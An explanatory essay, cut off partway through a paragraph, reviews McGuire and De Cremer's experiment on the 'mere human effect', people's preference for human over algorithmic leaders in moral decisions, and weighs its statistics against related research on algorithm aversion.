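# McGuire and De Cremer on the "mere human effect": why people prefer human leaders to algorithms

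## What the experiment asked, did and found

The "mere human effect" is a preference for human leaders over algorithms that holds even when people know nothing about the leader except that he or she is human. Jack McGuire and David De Cremer (2022) named it in *Algorithms, leadership, and morality*, which reports an experiment that placed participants in a fictional company and showed them a moral decision from higher up. People who thought an algorithm had made the decision found it less fair, less trustworthy and less legitimate than people who thought a human leader had made it. They were also less willing to accept it and thought worse of the company. Telling some participants that their human leader was humble made no significant difference.

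When the article came out in July 2022, McGuire was a doctoral student at the National University of Singapore and De Cremer was a professor at its business school. McGuire had spent the two years to July 2019 at the University of Cambridge, where he managed an experimental laboratory and worked as De Cremer's research assistant (McGuire, 2021). The same curriculum vitae lists, as work in progress, a project with three completed studies on whether employees find automated performance reviews fair when they can speak up to a humble leader, so he was already studying humility before this experiment was published. A later version (McGuire, 2025) dates the end of his doctorate to 2023 and lists a post as assistant professor at Singapore Management University from 2025.

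De Cremer's broader view is that humans should lead and algorithms should assist. In *Can Algorithms Help Us Decide Who to Trust?*, De Cremer, McGuire and colleagues (2019) wrote that people show a strong aversion, at least in some cases, to algorithms that act on their own. De Cremer and McGuire (2022) then found in two experiments, reported in *Human-algorithm collaboration works best if humans lead (because it is fair!)*, that people consider it unfair to work with an algorithm when the algorithm leads. People may prefer a human leader because they expect that leader to be a decent person, or simply because the leader is human. The 2022 experiment on the "mere human effect" tried to distinguish between these two explanations.

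### Algorithms in charge, and what people made of them

*Blame the Machine?*, an experiment on human resource management, defines an algorithm as a set of mathematical instructions that help calculate the solution to a problem without explicit human intervention. An algorithmic leader is a computer system that makes decisions about employees that a human leader would normally make. Unlike ordinary office software, it has authority over staff. For example, it might set the shifts that staff have to work next week, rather than suggest them to a manager.

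People seem to care whether software helps them reach a decision or makes it for them. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* summarizes work by Sela on online dispute resolution, in which people thought well of the procedure when software acted as a mediator and helped the two sides settle, but badly of it when software acted as an arbitrator and imposed a result.

Algorithm aversion is a tendency to reject a decision or advice, or rate it lower, because an algorithm produced it. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* collects slightly different definitions that researchers used before 2022. Kawaguchi (2021) defined it as obeying inferior human decisions despite understanding that the algorithm does better. Niszczota and Kaszás (2020) required only that people prefer a human's advice when they can choose.

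This distinction matters because anyone can compare a sales forecast with the actual sales and show that a person who ignored the algorithm did worse as a result, but moral decisions can't be checked this way. Nobody can show that the participants in McGuire and De Cremer's experiment rejected a better decision, only that they thought less of a decision when it came from an algorithm. They showed aversion in the wider sense, which doesn't imply that they were making a mistake.

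Much of the early evidence came from forecasting and advice. *Blame the Machine?* describes one experiment in which 130 graduate business students predicted stock prices with the help of a forecast. They discounted the forecast's accuracy much more when it was labelled as an algorithm's work than when the same forecast was labelled as a human's.

Still, people were not hostile to algorithms in every study. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, cites a survey by Helberger and colleagues in which 54% of respondents believed that artificial intelligence makes fairer decisions, while 33% believed that humans do. The fourth study in *Robo-investment aversion* found no general aversion to algorithms in a forecasting task, though people used human advice differently when the investments were morally controversial.

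In *Artificial fairness?*, a study of police decisions, participants trusted decisions by a human more than decisions by an algorithm, with mean scores of 0.155 and −0.156 on a scale centred near zero. Nearly all of that gap came from decisions about whole areas, where the human scored about 0.6 higher. When the decision concerned an individual, human and algorithm scored almost the same. McGuire and De Cremer could therefore expect aversion to an algorithmic leader in their experiment, but they could not be sure of it.

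### Why employees' beliefs about a decision matter

McGuire and De Cremer asked about fairness, trustworthiness and legitimacy, which are similar but distinct. Employees see a decision as fair if they think the leader reached it in a just way, and as trustworthy if they feel able to rely on whoever made it. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision-maker is entitled to decide and should be followed. Staff may accept that a new manager has the right to set the budget and still think the budget is unfair.

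These are all beliefs, and McGuire and De Cremer explain in a note that they chose them because research on leadership deals with how employees see their leader's decisions. The answers don't show whether an outside auditor would call the decision fair. In the research they cite, employees' sense of fair treatment helps to predict whether they will quit, behave unethically or even become whistleblowers.

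*For Me or Against Me?* uses fairness heuristic theory to explain why perceived fairness matters so much. Employees often cannot tell whether an authority will exploit them in future, but they can judge how it reached a decision, and they treat a fair procedure as a sign that the authority deserves trust. Someone who gets a disappointing result from a fair procedure is therefore more likely to accept it, keep cooperating and stay committed to the organisation. De Cremer was working on fairness long before he studied algorithms, and in 2005 he and the psychologist Tom Tyler published an article on fair procedures and how people react to change in organisations.

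A company that hands decisions to an algorithm may face resistance that a manager would not have met, even if the algorithm decides exactly as the manager would have. This could happen if employees regard the algorithm's decisions as less fair or less legitimate.

### Inside the simulated company

McGuire and De Cremer recruited participants on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each participant joined a simulated organisation and saw a chart of its hierarchy. Each then took part in what looked like a random draw for positions, but every participant got "Employee 2".

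Participants then waited while the screen showed a bar with a dark blue square sliding from left to right. After several seconds, a counter moved up a step. The bar was a looped animation meant to make participants believe that the system was connecting them and that they had to wait until it was ready.

Many studies of algorithms simply give people a paragraph to read and ask them to imagine being the employee in it. Here each participant had a job title, a place below someone else and, apparently, other people taking part alongside them. This staging made it easier to feel like a subordinate, at least for a few minutes. But no participant's real salary or promotion depended on what the leader did, and none of them had to work under that leader the following week.

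Then the organisation faced what the researchers call a business moral dilemma, in which it had to choose a sponsor. The leader chose a firm named Bauer Industries. The article's appendices name the sponsor but don't include the text of the dilemma or the words that introduced the humble leader. Both would help in interpreting the results. Participants who thought Bauer Industries was a poor choice were judging something quite different from those who would have chosen it too.

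What varied was the leader. Participants fell into three conditions:

- an algorithmic leader;
- a human leader, about whom they learned nothing of moral interest;
- a humble human leader.

Leader humility is a leader's willingness to admit their own limits, credit others and learn from them. *The Impact of Humble Leadership on the Green Innovation Performance*, a study of Chinese manufacturers, gives two everyday examples: valuing others' contributions and being open to their advice. McGuire and De Cremer treated humility as one example of the moral values a leader may have.

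If people prefer human leaders because they care about a leader's moral qualities and want some evidence of them, the humble leader, who comes with such evidence, should do better than the human leader who comes with none. If they prefer them simply for being human, the two human leaders should do about equally well, and both should beat the algorithm. The experiment had no fourth condition with an algorithm that admitted its limits or deferred to others, so it could not show whether such a description would have helped the algorithm.

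To make the algorithm believable, the researchers showed participants an illustration of the code that had supposedly chosen Bauer Industries. This probably gave the impression of an algorithmic authority, as they intended. But most people cannot read code, so it gives them no reasons to weigh. If the human leaders came with nothing comparable, the conditions differed in more than whether the leader was human, and the code may account for some of the algorithm's low ratings.

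### How many people, and how big an effect

Before they began, McGuire and De Cremer calculated that they needed about 176 participants. The calculation rests on three numbers.

The first, alpha, is the risk researchers accept of declaring a difference when none exists. They set it at .05, or 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, if it is as large as the researchers assume, and they set it at 90%.

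The assumed size was a Cohen's f of 0.3. Cohen's f compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them:

f = standard deviation of the group means ÷ standard deviation within the groups

By the statistician Jacob Cohen's rules of thumb, an f of 0.25 is a medium effect and 0.40 a large one. The researchers went on to find two groups level and a third below them. With groups of equal size, an f of 0.3 in that pattern puts the third group about 0.64 of a standard deviation below the other two, a gap one would expect to notice easily.

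McGuire and De Cremer narrowly missed their target sample size after excluding people who failed an attention check, which catches those who click through without reading. In a note, they point out that many researchers accept 80% power, which requires fewer participants, and that they had set a stricter standard. That is a reasonable defence of the comparison between the algorithm and humans, because a few missing participants do not create a difference where there is none.

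### From the leader to the verdict

McGuire and De Cremer report that the type of leader affected how fair, trustworthy and legitimate the decision seemed, and that these perceptions were associated with acceptance of the decision and with the organisation's reputation. The algorithmic leader did worse on all of these measures than both the human leader and the humble human leader.

The reputation result widens the finding, because participants held the decision against the organisation that had put the algorithm in charge as well as against the algorithm itself.

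The abstract gives the direction of these differences but no group means, test statistics or final count of participants. Readers can conclude that the algorithm did worse, but not by how much.

The links in the chain are what statisticians call indirect effects. An indirect effect is the part of a treatment's statistical effect on an outcome that runs through a third measured variable, in this case perceived fairness, say. Working it out takes two steps. First, estimate how much the perception changes when an algorithm replaces a human; call that *a*. Then estimate how much acceptance changes with each extra point of perceived fairness, among people who had the same kind of leader; call that *b*. The indirect effect is the product:

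indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate a decision 1 point less fair when an algorithm makes it, and that each point of perceived fairness raises acceptance by half a point. The algorithm then lowers acceptance by half a point through its effect on fairness. Any remaining effect on acceptance is the direct effect, which runs through something other than fairness.

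The experiment gives stronger evidence that *a* is a causal effect than that *b* is. People were assigned to leaders at random, so the groups were alike before they met their leaders. But nobody assigned people to feel that a decision was fair. They reported both that feeling and their acceptance of the decision. Somebody who disliked the choice of Bauer Industries from the start might reject it first and call it unfair afterwards, and the product *a* × *b* would look much the same. So the experiment is good evidence that the algorithm lowered people's opinion of the decision, but weaker evidence that this lower opinion caused them to resist it, though earlier research on fairness makes that plausible.

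McGuire and De Cremer found no significant difference between the two human leaders on any main or indirect effect, and concluded from this that people prefer human leaders primarily because they are human.

The phrase "any main effect or any indirect effect" covers fewer separate findings than it seems to, because the missing indirect effects follow from the missing effects on perception. The researchers cite a method by Hayes and Preacher for experiments with more than two groups, in which each comparison has its own *a* but all share the same *b*. If describing the leader as humble barely changes perceived fairness, *a* for that comparison is close to zero, and so is the indirect effect, *a* × *b*, whatever the value of *b*.

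The sample size matters more here than it did for the algorithm. With 176 people in three equal groups, each group has about 59. The study was planned to have 90% power to detect a fairly large difference somewhere among the three groups. If humility improved people's ratings by a modest 0.3 of a standard deviation, a standard test between two groups of 59 would detect the improvement only a little more than a third of the time.

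## The authors' reading: being human is enough

The authors base their inference that being human is enough on one result in *Algorithms, leadership, and morality*. The humble leader, who came with a moral recommendation, did not do significantly better than the leader with no description, though both did better than the algorithm.

Two things make this reading more persuasive. Participants rated the algorithm and the humans differently on fairness, trust and legitimacy, so they weren't just ticking the middle of every scale. Humility was also a sensible virtue to test, because anyone choosing a sponsor on disputed moral grounds may well get it wrong, and a leader who admits limits and listens to others seems safer to trust with the choice. If even humility doesn't strengthen the preference for a human leader, perhaps people don't need evidence of a leader's virtue to prefer a human.

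McGuire and De Cremer conclude that people prefer human leaders "primarily because they are human", and "not necessarily" because those leaders hold certain moral values. They allow that character may matter, but claim that it matters less than being human, and that people can prefer a human leader to an algorithm even when the leader has shown no sign of moral character.

### Qualifying before showing any virtue

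The moral explanation for this is that a human qualifies to make moral decisions without having to show any particular virtue. Juries work in roughly this way. A court draws jurors from the adult public, presumes that they can tell right from wrong, and dismisses them only if something disqualifies them. They don't have to prove that they are unusually wise or kind. A humble juror may be a better juror, but an arrogant one has the same right to vote on the verdict.

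On this account, people first judge whether a leader is the kind of being that can make moral decisions at all, and only then how good it is at making them. The algorithm fails the first test. Both human leaders pass it, and humility can only help with the second. This would explain why the human leader who was given no description did so well, and the account would still hold if humility turned out to help a little.

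But what makes a human the right sort of being? "Because they are human" can mean two things here.

In the strong version, people value a human decision-maker simply for being human. They would prefer one even to a machine that understood the dilemma equally well, cared as much about the people affected and could answer for the result. Some people similarly prefer a handwritten letter to a printed one with the same words.

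In the weak version, participants take the word "human" as information about the leader. They presume that the leader can grasp what is at stake, feel for others and take responsibility. Psychologists study such presumptions under the name of mind perception. On this version, participants filled in a description themselves when the leader came without one.

If the weak version is right, an algorithmic leader could catch up with human leaders once employees believed it had the relevant capacities, but if the strong version is right, nothing a company did to the algorithm would be enough.

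McGuire and De Cremer's results fit both versions. The weak version is about moral capacities, which a leader can have without the virtue of humility. An arrogant manager, for example, may understand well that a decision will hurt someone. The experiment varied the human leaders' humility, but participants probably already thought both of them capable of moral judgement. Both versions therefore predict that participants will judge the two human leaders similarly and the algorithm less favourably. To separate the versions, researchers would need a human whom participants believe to lack moral capacities, or an algorithm they believe to have them.

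### Do people favour humans or mark down algorithms?

The name "mere human effect" implies that people prefer human leaders because they are human. Three weeks later, Morewedge (2022) presented the same idea in *Preference for human, not algorithm aversion*, arguing that researchers had misdescribed the pattern. People do sometimes favour humans over algorithms to their own detriment, but Morewedge attributes this to biased evaluations of themselves and of other humans rather than to a general dislike of algorithms.

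The distinction is hard to test because a gap between two ratings looks the same whether people raised one or lowered the other. A the comparison group told about the choice of sponsor, but not whether a human or an algorithm made it, would help. The human label would be raising ratings if this group's ratings matched the algorithm's, whereas the algorithm label would be lowering them if they matched the humans'. McGuire and De Cremer had no such group, so Morewedge's argument makes the name "mere human effect" more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

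Morewedge also narrows the claim, expecting the bias where people's identity is under threat and where the criteria for judging are ambiguous. The moral dilemma about a sponsor fits the second condition well, since participants had no agreed way of scoring the answer. It fits the first less well, because the algorithm took the leader's job and every participant was "Employee 2". If people favour humans because they think too well of them, they are crediting humans with qualities, which is closer to the weak version than to the strong one.

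*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes "softer" forms of aversion, in which people prefer human decision-makers in the abstract without clear evidence of which performs better. The leadership experiment fits this description because participants had no track record for either kind of leader and had to rely on what they already believed about humans and algorithms.

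### When people do know the track record

In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) gave participants the missing information about past performance. They surveyed about 9,000 people in the United States. Some read a scenario about releasing defendants before trial, and others read one about bank loans. Each person saw ten pairs of decision-makers and chose one from each pair. Every profile listed how often the decision-maker's leniency had led to a crime or an unpaid loan, and how often it had wrongly jailed or refused loans to white people and people from minorities.

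Roughly 3,000 of these respondents compared a human with an algorithm each time. Bansak and Paulson drew the performance figures for both from the same ranges, so neither was better on average, though one might be better in any given pair. Respondents still chose the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points in the crime scenario (about 54% to 46%) and 4.3 in the loans scenario. They also rated the humans' performance higher.

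This is good independent evidence that the label "human" by itself makes people prefer a leader, though not by much. An algorithm with a crime rate 8 percentage points lower than an otherwise identical human's would have been equally preferred. The preference also varied a lot between groups. In the crime scenario, it was 4.5 points among Democrats and 12.7 among Republicans.

Respondents' beliefs about the real world explain much of the preference. In the crime scenario, about 40% thought humans are both fairer and better at keeping crime down, and they chose the human 63% of the time. About 33% thought the same of algorithms, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Bansak and Paulson conclude that the first group largely drives the overall preference. This group seems to have taken "human" as a sign of quality even with the performance figures in front of them, much as the weak version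 would predict.

The remaining respondents may offer some support for the strong version. They thought one type of decision-maker fairer and the other more effective, and the published percentages imply that they chose the human about 53% of the time in both scenarios. This preference is very small, and some of them may have cared more about whichever quality they credited to humans. Bansak and Paulson also had not planned to compare respondents by belief, and people who already like human judges may say that human judges perform better for that reason.

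Other experiments found the opposite preference. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), participants learned that a human's recommendations and an algorithm's were equally accurate on average, and they picked the algorithm's in 66% of choices. When they could adjust the recommendation afterwards, the share rose by another 7 points. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) also found a preference for the algorithm, in a decision that is moral by most standards. Over 60% of its laboratory participants wanted the algorithm to decide how to redistribute money, so restricting the mere human effect to moral decisions, as opposed to technical matters like accuracy, would not explain the conflicting results. If the strong version is true, people must value a human decision-maker as one consideration among several, and others can outweigh it.

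### Judging a decision and living with it

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies, on advice from humans and from AI. People who had to decide whether to follow the advice generally preferred it to come from a human, which the researchers call a "human superiority effect". There was no significant difference among people who only evaluated the advice. The preference for humans was also weaker when the matter felt distant, for example because it had little personal relevance.

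Participants in the simulated company were somewhere between these two positions. Like bystanders, they rated a decision that someone else had already made, but they also had to say whether they accepted it, and the staging made them part of the organisation that the decision affected. The meta-analysis suggests that this staging mattered. A study that asked people to read about another company's sponsor might have found a smaller gap, or none. Real employees, who have far more at stake than Prolific participants, might show a larger one.

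The support is indirect, because people can ignore advice more easily than they can ignore a boss. The American Marketing Association's health plan example also points to the weak version. The association says people are more likely to adopt a plan that a human recommends because they perceive empathy and trust, qualities they expect from a human.

### A missing difference is not an equality

The authors' reading depends on the two human leaders having done about equally well, and this is where the statistical evidence is weakest. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. If the data would not be surprising, there may be no difference, or the difference may be too small for the sample to reveal.

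Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = difference between two group means ÷ standard deviation within the groups

If ratings on a seven-point scale typically spread about 1.2 points around their average, a *d* of 0.3 is a difference of 0.36 points. By Cohen's rules of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

This illustration is based on the planned sample, not the experiment's results, and assumes about 58 people per condition. With groups of that size, the experiment would usually miss a true humility effect of *d* = 0.3. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 175 people per group, nearly as many as were planned for the whole experiment.

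Now suppose that the two human leaders had received exactly the same average rating. The uncertainty around that zero would be:

standard error of *d* ≈ √(1/58 + 1/58) ≈ 0.19

95% interval ≈ 0 ± 1.98 × 0.19 ≈ ± 0.37

So in a sample of this size, even a perfect tie would be compatible with humility raising or lowering ratings by over a third of a standard deviation. That is more than half of the 0.64 gap that the researchers planned for.

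An equivalence test would address the problem by requiring evidence that any difference is small. The researchers would first choose the smallest difference they care about, say 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, and then check whether a 90% confidence interval fits entirely between −0.3 and +0.3. With 58 people per group, that interval extends about 0.31 to each side of the estimate, so it would not fit even if the observed difference were zero. If humility truly made no difference, the study would need roughly 190 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing. The smaller sample could pass with a margin of 0.5, but "equivalent" would then include differences that most researchers call medium.

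The word "primarily" needs a separate test because it implies that the gap between the algorithm and the undescribed human is larger than the gap between the undescribed human and the humble human. Both gaps depend on the same middle group. If people in that group happened to rate generously, the first gap would widen and the second would shrink, and both errors would favour the authors' conclusion. Even if humility truly made no difference, a direct test of whether the first gap is larger would be significant only about half the time with the planned numbers. The basic finding against the algorithm is safer, since the humble leader also scored higher than the algorithm.

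The authors' reading may still be right. The results count against a large benefit from humility, and they show that people preferred a human even when they hadn't been told about humility. But humility could help a little, or even moderately.

### The leaders nobody met

Humility is also only one virtue, and perhaps not the one participants most wanted. Someone worried that the company had chosen a sponsor for bad reasons might care more about honesty, courage or a record of treating people fairly. A leader who admits limits can also seem both more open to correction and less sure of the decision, and if some participants reacted one way and some the other, the average would hardly change. Or participants may have read the description as the usual praise companies give their managers. Asking them how humble they thought the leader was would help rule that out.

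McGuire and De Cremer didn't test a humble algorithm either, though Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, came closer to testing one. People followed moral advice from an AI supervisor less than the same kind of advice from a human, which agrees with McGuire and De Cremer. But they followed it more when the researchers made the AI more humanlike, and people who tend to see human qualities in things also complied more. So at least part of an AI supervisor's disadvantage can shrink while it remains a machine. This counts against the strong version, unless people respond to a humanlike machine as if it were partly human.

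The experiment also didn't include a bad human leader. Both human leaders were either unknown or admirable, so it shows that people will accept a human without proof of virtue, but not whether they would accept one known to have behaved badly. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (2022) made a similar comparison for decisions about who gets what. Most people in its first study preferred a human to an AI, although they thought the AI would be more impartial. The second study introduced a human whom participants knew to be biased, and the researchers expected people to turn to the AI when the bias went against them. McGuire and De Cremer could have tested the mere human effect in a similar way by including a leader known to have taken money from Bauer Industries.

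All the participants also judged the same kind of decision, the choice of a sponsor. If a company were deciding whom to dismiss, employees might want to know much more about a leader's character, and humility might matter a lot. Results from one dilemma can't show whether being human is enough for moral decisions in general or only for this one.

The measured links between leader, fairness and acceptance don't show which version is right either, because both versions predict that the algorithm's decision will seem less fair, trustworthy and legitimate. McGuire and De Cremer could have varied fairness directly, for instance by telling half the participants that an independent panel had reviewed the decision and found the procedure sound. If those participants then accepted the algorithm's decision as readily as the human's, people's resistance to the algorithm would have come largely from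 doubts about how it decided. There would be better evidence for the strong version if people still preferred the human's decision even when they thought both were equally fair.

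## Other readings: expected qualities, tasks and outcomes

Other researchers explain reactions to algorithms without assuming that people prefer humans as such. Some argue that people respond to qualities they expect a machine to lack, such as feelings or concern for others, which is close to the weak version of the mere human effect. Others argue that people have no fixed preference and favour a human for some tasks and outcomes and an algorithm for others. If so, McGuire and De Cremer's single dilemma shows only part of the pattern.

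A researcher can hold both positions, because lacking the same quality can count against a machine in one setting and in its favor in another. For example, someone who doubts that software can feel pity may also doubt that it can hold a grudge.

### What people think a machine lacks

Researchers who study mind perception distinguish two capacities that people see in others. Agency is the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, and experience is the capacity to feel emotions and sensations such as fear and pain. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that both are matters of degree. People tend to see some agency in machines, since a computer can play chess, but almost no experience.

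Bigman and Gray (2018) argued in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* that people want anyone who makes a moral decision to have a full mind. They ran nine studies on driving, parole, medicine and war. In the first, 242 people in the United States and Canada read about a new car model in which either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make life-and-death decisions. They rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.33 for the human and 2.80 for the program. The difference is 1.6 standard deviations, two and a half times the difference McGuire and De Cremer planned their experiment to detect.

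Participants may have given the low score only because they expected the program to decide badly. In later studies, Bigman and Gray therefore told participants how a medical or military decision had turned out. Participants still found it less acceptable for a machine to have made the decision, even when the outcome was good.

Participants' beliefs about the machines' minds statistically accounted for some of the aversion. This indirect effect has the same weakness as the one through fairness in the leadership experiment, because dislike of the machine may have come before the belief. A better test is to change the belief. The aversion did not shrink when Bigman and Gray raised the machine's perceived capacity to feel, but it did when the machine only advised and a human made the final decision. Greater expertise also reduced the aversion, but only when the researchers made the machine's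 advantage very obvious.

The failed attempt counts against the idea that people reject machines for lacking feelings. But participants may still have seen the machine as far less than human, and Bigman and Gray claim only that the lack of a mind explains part of the aversion. Their findings are consistent with McGuire and De Cremer's result but count against its explanation.

People may also expect a machine to reason about morality in the wrong way. Myers and Everett (2025) found that people expect artificial moral advisers to judge actions by their overall consequences, and that they distrust advisers who do (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*). Participants in the simulated company may have suspected the algorithm of weighing harms against benefits when they wanted it to respect a principle.

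### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Researchers writing in HKUST Business Review in 2025 found that workers trusted AI managers much less than human managers, although both made exactly the same decisions. The researchers explain this using a model in which trust depends on ability (being good at the job), integrity (keeping to sound principles) and benevolence (caring about others).

They think AI managers do well on ability and integrity. Software can coordinate pick-ups and drop-offs better than a human dispatcher, and employees worry less that it will judge them or misuse their data. AI managers fall short on benevolence, because workers who know their boss is a machine know that it feels nothing, however well it imitates concern.

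If that is right, the weak and strong versions of the mere human effect are almost impossible to tell apart in practice. Employees would be rejecting the machine because it doesn't care about them, not because it is a machine. But if they are sure that no machine can care, a company can't overcome their objection by improving how the machine treats them.

The account also implies that people should have trusted McGuire and De Cremer's humble leader more than the one with no description, because a boss who listens and gives others credit seems more caring. McGuire and De Cremer didn't find this, though they could have missed a small benefit.

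In *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises*, Fousiani, Cremer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, with 258 and 248 employees, to test whether human-like traits can help a machine. (Lorenz Cremer, the second author, is not David De Cremer.) Each participant read about an algorithmic manager that had either many human-like traits or few, and that broke a promise. The promise was either transactional (a specific exchange, such as a reward for a task) or relational (something like long-term support).

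In experiments by Fousiani and colleagues, employees found the outcome less fair when an algorithmic manager broke a transactional promise, especially if it seemed machine-like. In the second experiment they also saw such a manager as more rigid, and employees who found it more rigid tended to find the outcome less fair. So employees were harshest when the machine failed at something they expect machines to do well, and human-like traits softened their judgement. The experiments had no human manager for comparison, so they neither contradict the mere human effect nor show that such traits would close the gap between algorithmic and human managers. Fousiani and colleagues also warn that encouraging employees to treat software as a person may undermine accountability.

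### Doubting an algorithm and disliking it

Someone may mark down an algorithm because they think it is worse at the job, or because they dislike getting a decision from an algorithm however good it is. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, calls these belief-based and preference-based partiality. They correspond roughly to the weak and strong versions of the mere human effect. In simplified notation, Antoniou's model is:

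aversion = *w* × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

*w* = precision of prior beliefs ÷ (precision of prior beliefs + precision of the evidence)

The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1 and falls as people get clearer evidence about the work in front of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone believes humans are 2 points better than algorithms and dislikes algorithms half a point more than humans. If the evidence is vague and *w* is 0.8, the aversion is 0.8 × 2 + 0.5, or 2.1 points. If the evidence is clear and *w* is 0.1, the aversion is 0.7 points. If the evidence is perfect, *w* is 0 and only the half point of dislike remains.

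Antoniou tested the model on 349 people in the United Kingdom, who judged whether answers to five economics questions were correct and earned 50 pence for each correct judgement. Some saw questions with clear mathematical answers, and others saw policy questions that called for more judgement, such as whether a rent freeze would ease a housing crisis. Antoniou told them that the answers came from human economists or from algorithms, or told them nothing about the source. Beliefs about ability would be the cause if people marked algorithms down only on the policy questions, and dislike would be the cause if they marked them down equally on both kinds.

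They did neither to any significant degree. Antoniou scored each participant from −5 to 5, taking the number of answers they judged correct minus the number they judged incorrect. Compared with the algorithm label, the human label raised this score by 0.26 on the policy questions and lowered it by 0.12 on the mathematical ones. The experiment could have missed a modest aversion, since it had only about a 52% chance of detecting a difference of 0.34 standard deviations on the policy questions.

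Unlike McGuire and De Cremer, Antoniou also had a comparison group that knew nothing about the source of the answers. On the mathematical questions, people scored the answers 1.16 higher than this group did when they thought an algorithm had provided them, and 1.04 higher when they thought economists had. The algorithm label therefore raised ratings about as much as the human label.

None of this refutes the mere human effect, because checking an economics answer is not a moral decision and the algorithm had no authority over anyone. Antoniou's method would also be hard to apply to a moral dilemma. It separates dislike from belief by giving people clearer evidence, but no evidence can clearly show that a leader chose well when people disagree about what a good choice is.

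### Choosing an algorithm, then preferring the human's decision

Chugunova and Luhan present a more direct challenge, since their participants mostly chose an algorithm to redistribute money. The version they published in 2024 had 212 participants, nearly all students. Most earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. The participants then formed pairs, and each person chose whether an algorithm or a human with no stake in the money should redistribute the pair's tokens. They did this six times, with different partners.

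Chugunova and Luhan expected people to choose the algorithm mainly when a human might be biased. To test this, they revealed to some participants which of two paintings everyone preferred, a trivial detail that can make people favour their own group. The share of participants choosing the algorithm was almost the same with this detail (63.9%) as without it (63.3%).

Participants later learned who had made each decision and rated its fairness. They rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer on a seven-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for how much each person had gained or lost. The gap shrank to about an eighth of a point and was not significant in a larger analysis that included people who had no choice of decision-maker. Consistency mattered much more. Participants rated decisions that followed no single principle of fairness nearly 1.4 points less fair, whether a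 human or the algorithm had made them. Such decisions made up 13% of the algorithm's decisions and 3% of the humans'.

So people can choose an algorithm beforehand and still rate a human's decisions higher afterwards. They may picture a rule that treats everyone alike when they choose, but may want to feel that somebody thought about their case once they see the result. McGuire and De Cremer measured only judgements made afterwards. Chugunova and Luhan's results therefore contradict the mere human effect if it means that people would choose a human to decide, but weakly support it if it means that people rate a human's decisions higher.

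The kind of algorithm may matter too. This algorithm used a survey of 506 people about what a fair division would be, and participants knew it reflected the views of several hundred people. Some participants may have been choosing the judgement of many humans over that of one stranger.

### Bad news from a machine

The six experiments in *For Me or Against Me?*, with a total of 2,794 participants, also cast doubt on a general preference for humans when people judge decisions afterwards. Participants thought an AI was fairer than a human when the decision went against them, but their judgements of fairness did not differ significantly when it went in their favour.

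In the first experiment, 177 students imagined being interns in a dispute over a job offer and credit for a project. Those who lost rated the AI system 0.72 points fairer than a human resources manager on a seven-point scale. Those who won rated the manager 0.23 points fairer, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Another experiment gave 218 students a real but minor disappointment. After practising clicking on dots, they learned that either an AI or a research assistant had found their performance unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more rounds. They saw the AI as fairer than the research assistant. Its perceived lack of emotion helped to explain this, but its perceived objectivity did not. Bigman and Gray count a lack of feeling against machines, but in this experiment it helped the AI seem fairer.

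Reminding people that AI can be biased can weaken this advantage. In the last experiment, 1,092 people imagined missing out on a bonus, and some read a reminder that AI can learn the biases of the managers whose decisions it copies. With the reminder, the AI no longer seemed significantly fairer than the manager. Its fairness rating was about midway between the manager's and that of the AI without the reminder.

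Bonnefon and colleagues describe a similar pattern in research on discrimination. People feel less outrage when a machine discriminates than when a human does, perhaps because they suspect the human of doing it on purpose. Groups that fear biased human decisions may also be the least averse to letting machines decide.

These results contradict the idea of a mere human effect that covers all decisions at work. But they only limit McGuire and De Cremer's own finding, because the choice of a sponsor probably didn't feel like a personal loss to "Employee 2". Someone who has just lost a bonus wants to know whether the boss had something against them, while an employee watching the company choose a sponsor may care more about whether the boss has a conscience.

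### Speaking up and enforcing rules

*Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, a preprint by Wang, Sun and colleagues at Zhejiang University, reports experiments on how willing people in China would be to tell their leader about a problem at work. In the first, with 186 people, willingness averaged 7.13 out of 9 for an algorithmic leader and 6.70 for a human one. In the second, with 198 people, willingness was again higher for the algorithmic leader when the leader had shared out work badly, which the researchers call a cognitive task. The difference disappeared when colleagues were quarrelling and the leader had to restore cooperation, which they call an emotional task. In a third experiment, people saw the algorithmic leader as fairer and felt safer with it, which partly explained why they spoke up more.

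But speaking up to a leader is different from approving of its decisions. People may criticise an algorithm more readily because it can't take offence. The two leaders were also described unevenly in at least one scenario. Participants read that the algorithm was highly capable at reasoning and dialogue, but only that the human had three years' experience. The preprint's results limit the mere human effect without contradicting it, because they show an advantage for algorithmic leaders in people's willingness to speak up, which McGuire and De Cremer did not measure.

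Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, distinguish deciding what is right from making sure people stick to it, which they call moral compliance. An example of moral compliance is checking whether a company's suppliers obey an existing ban on forced labour.

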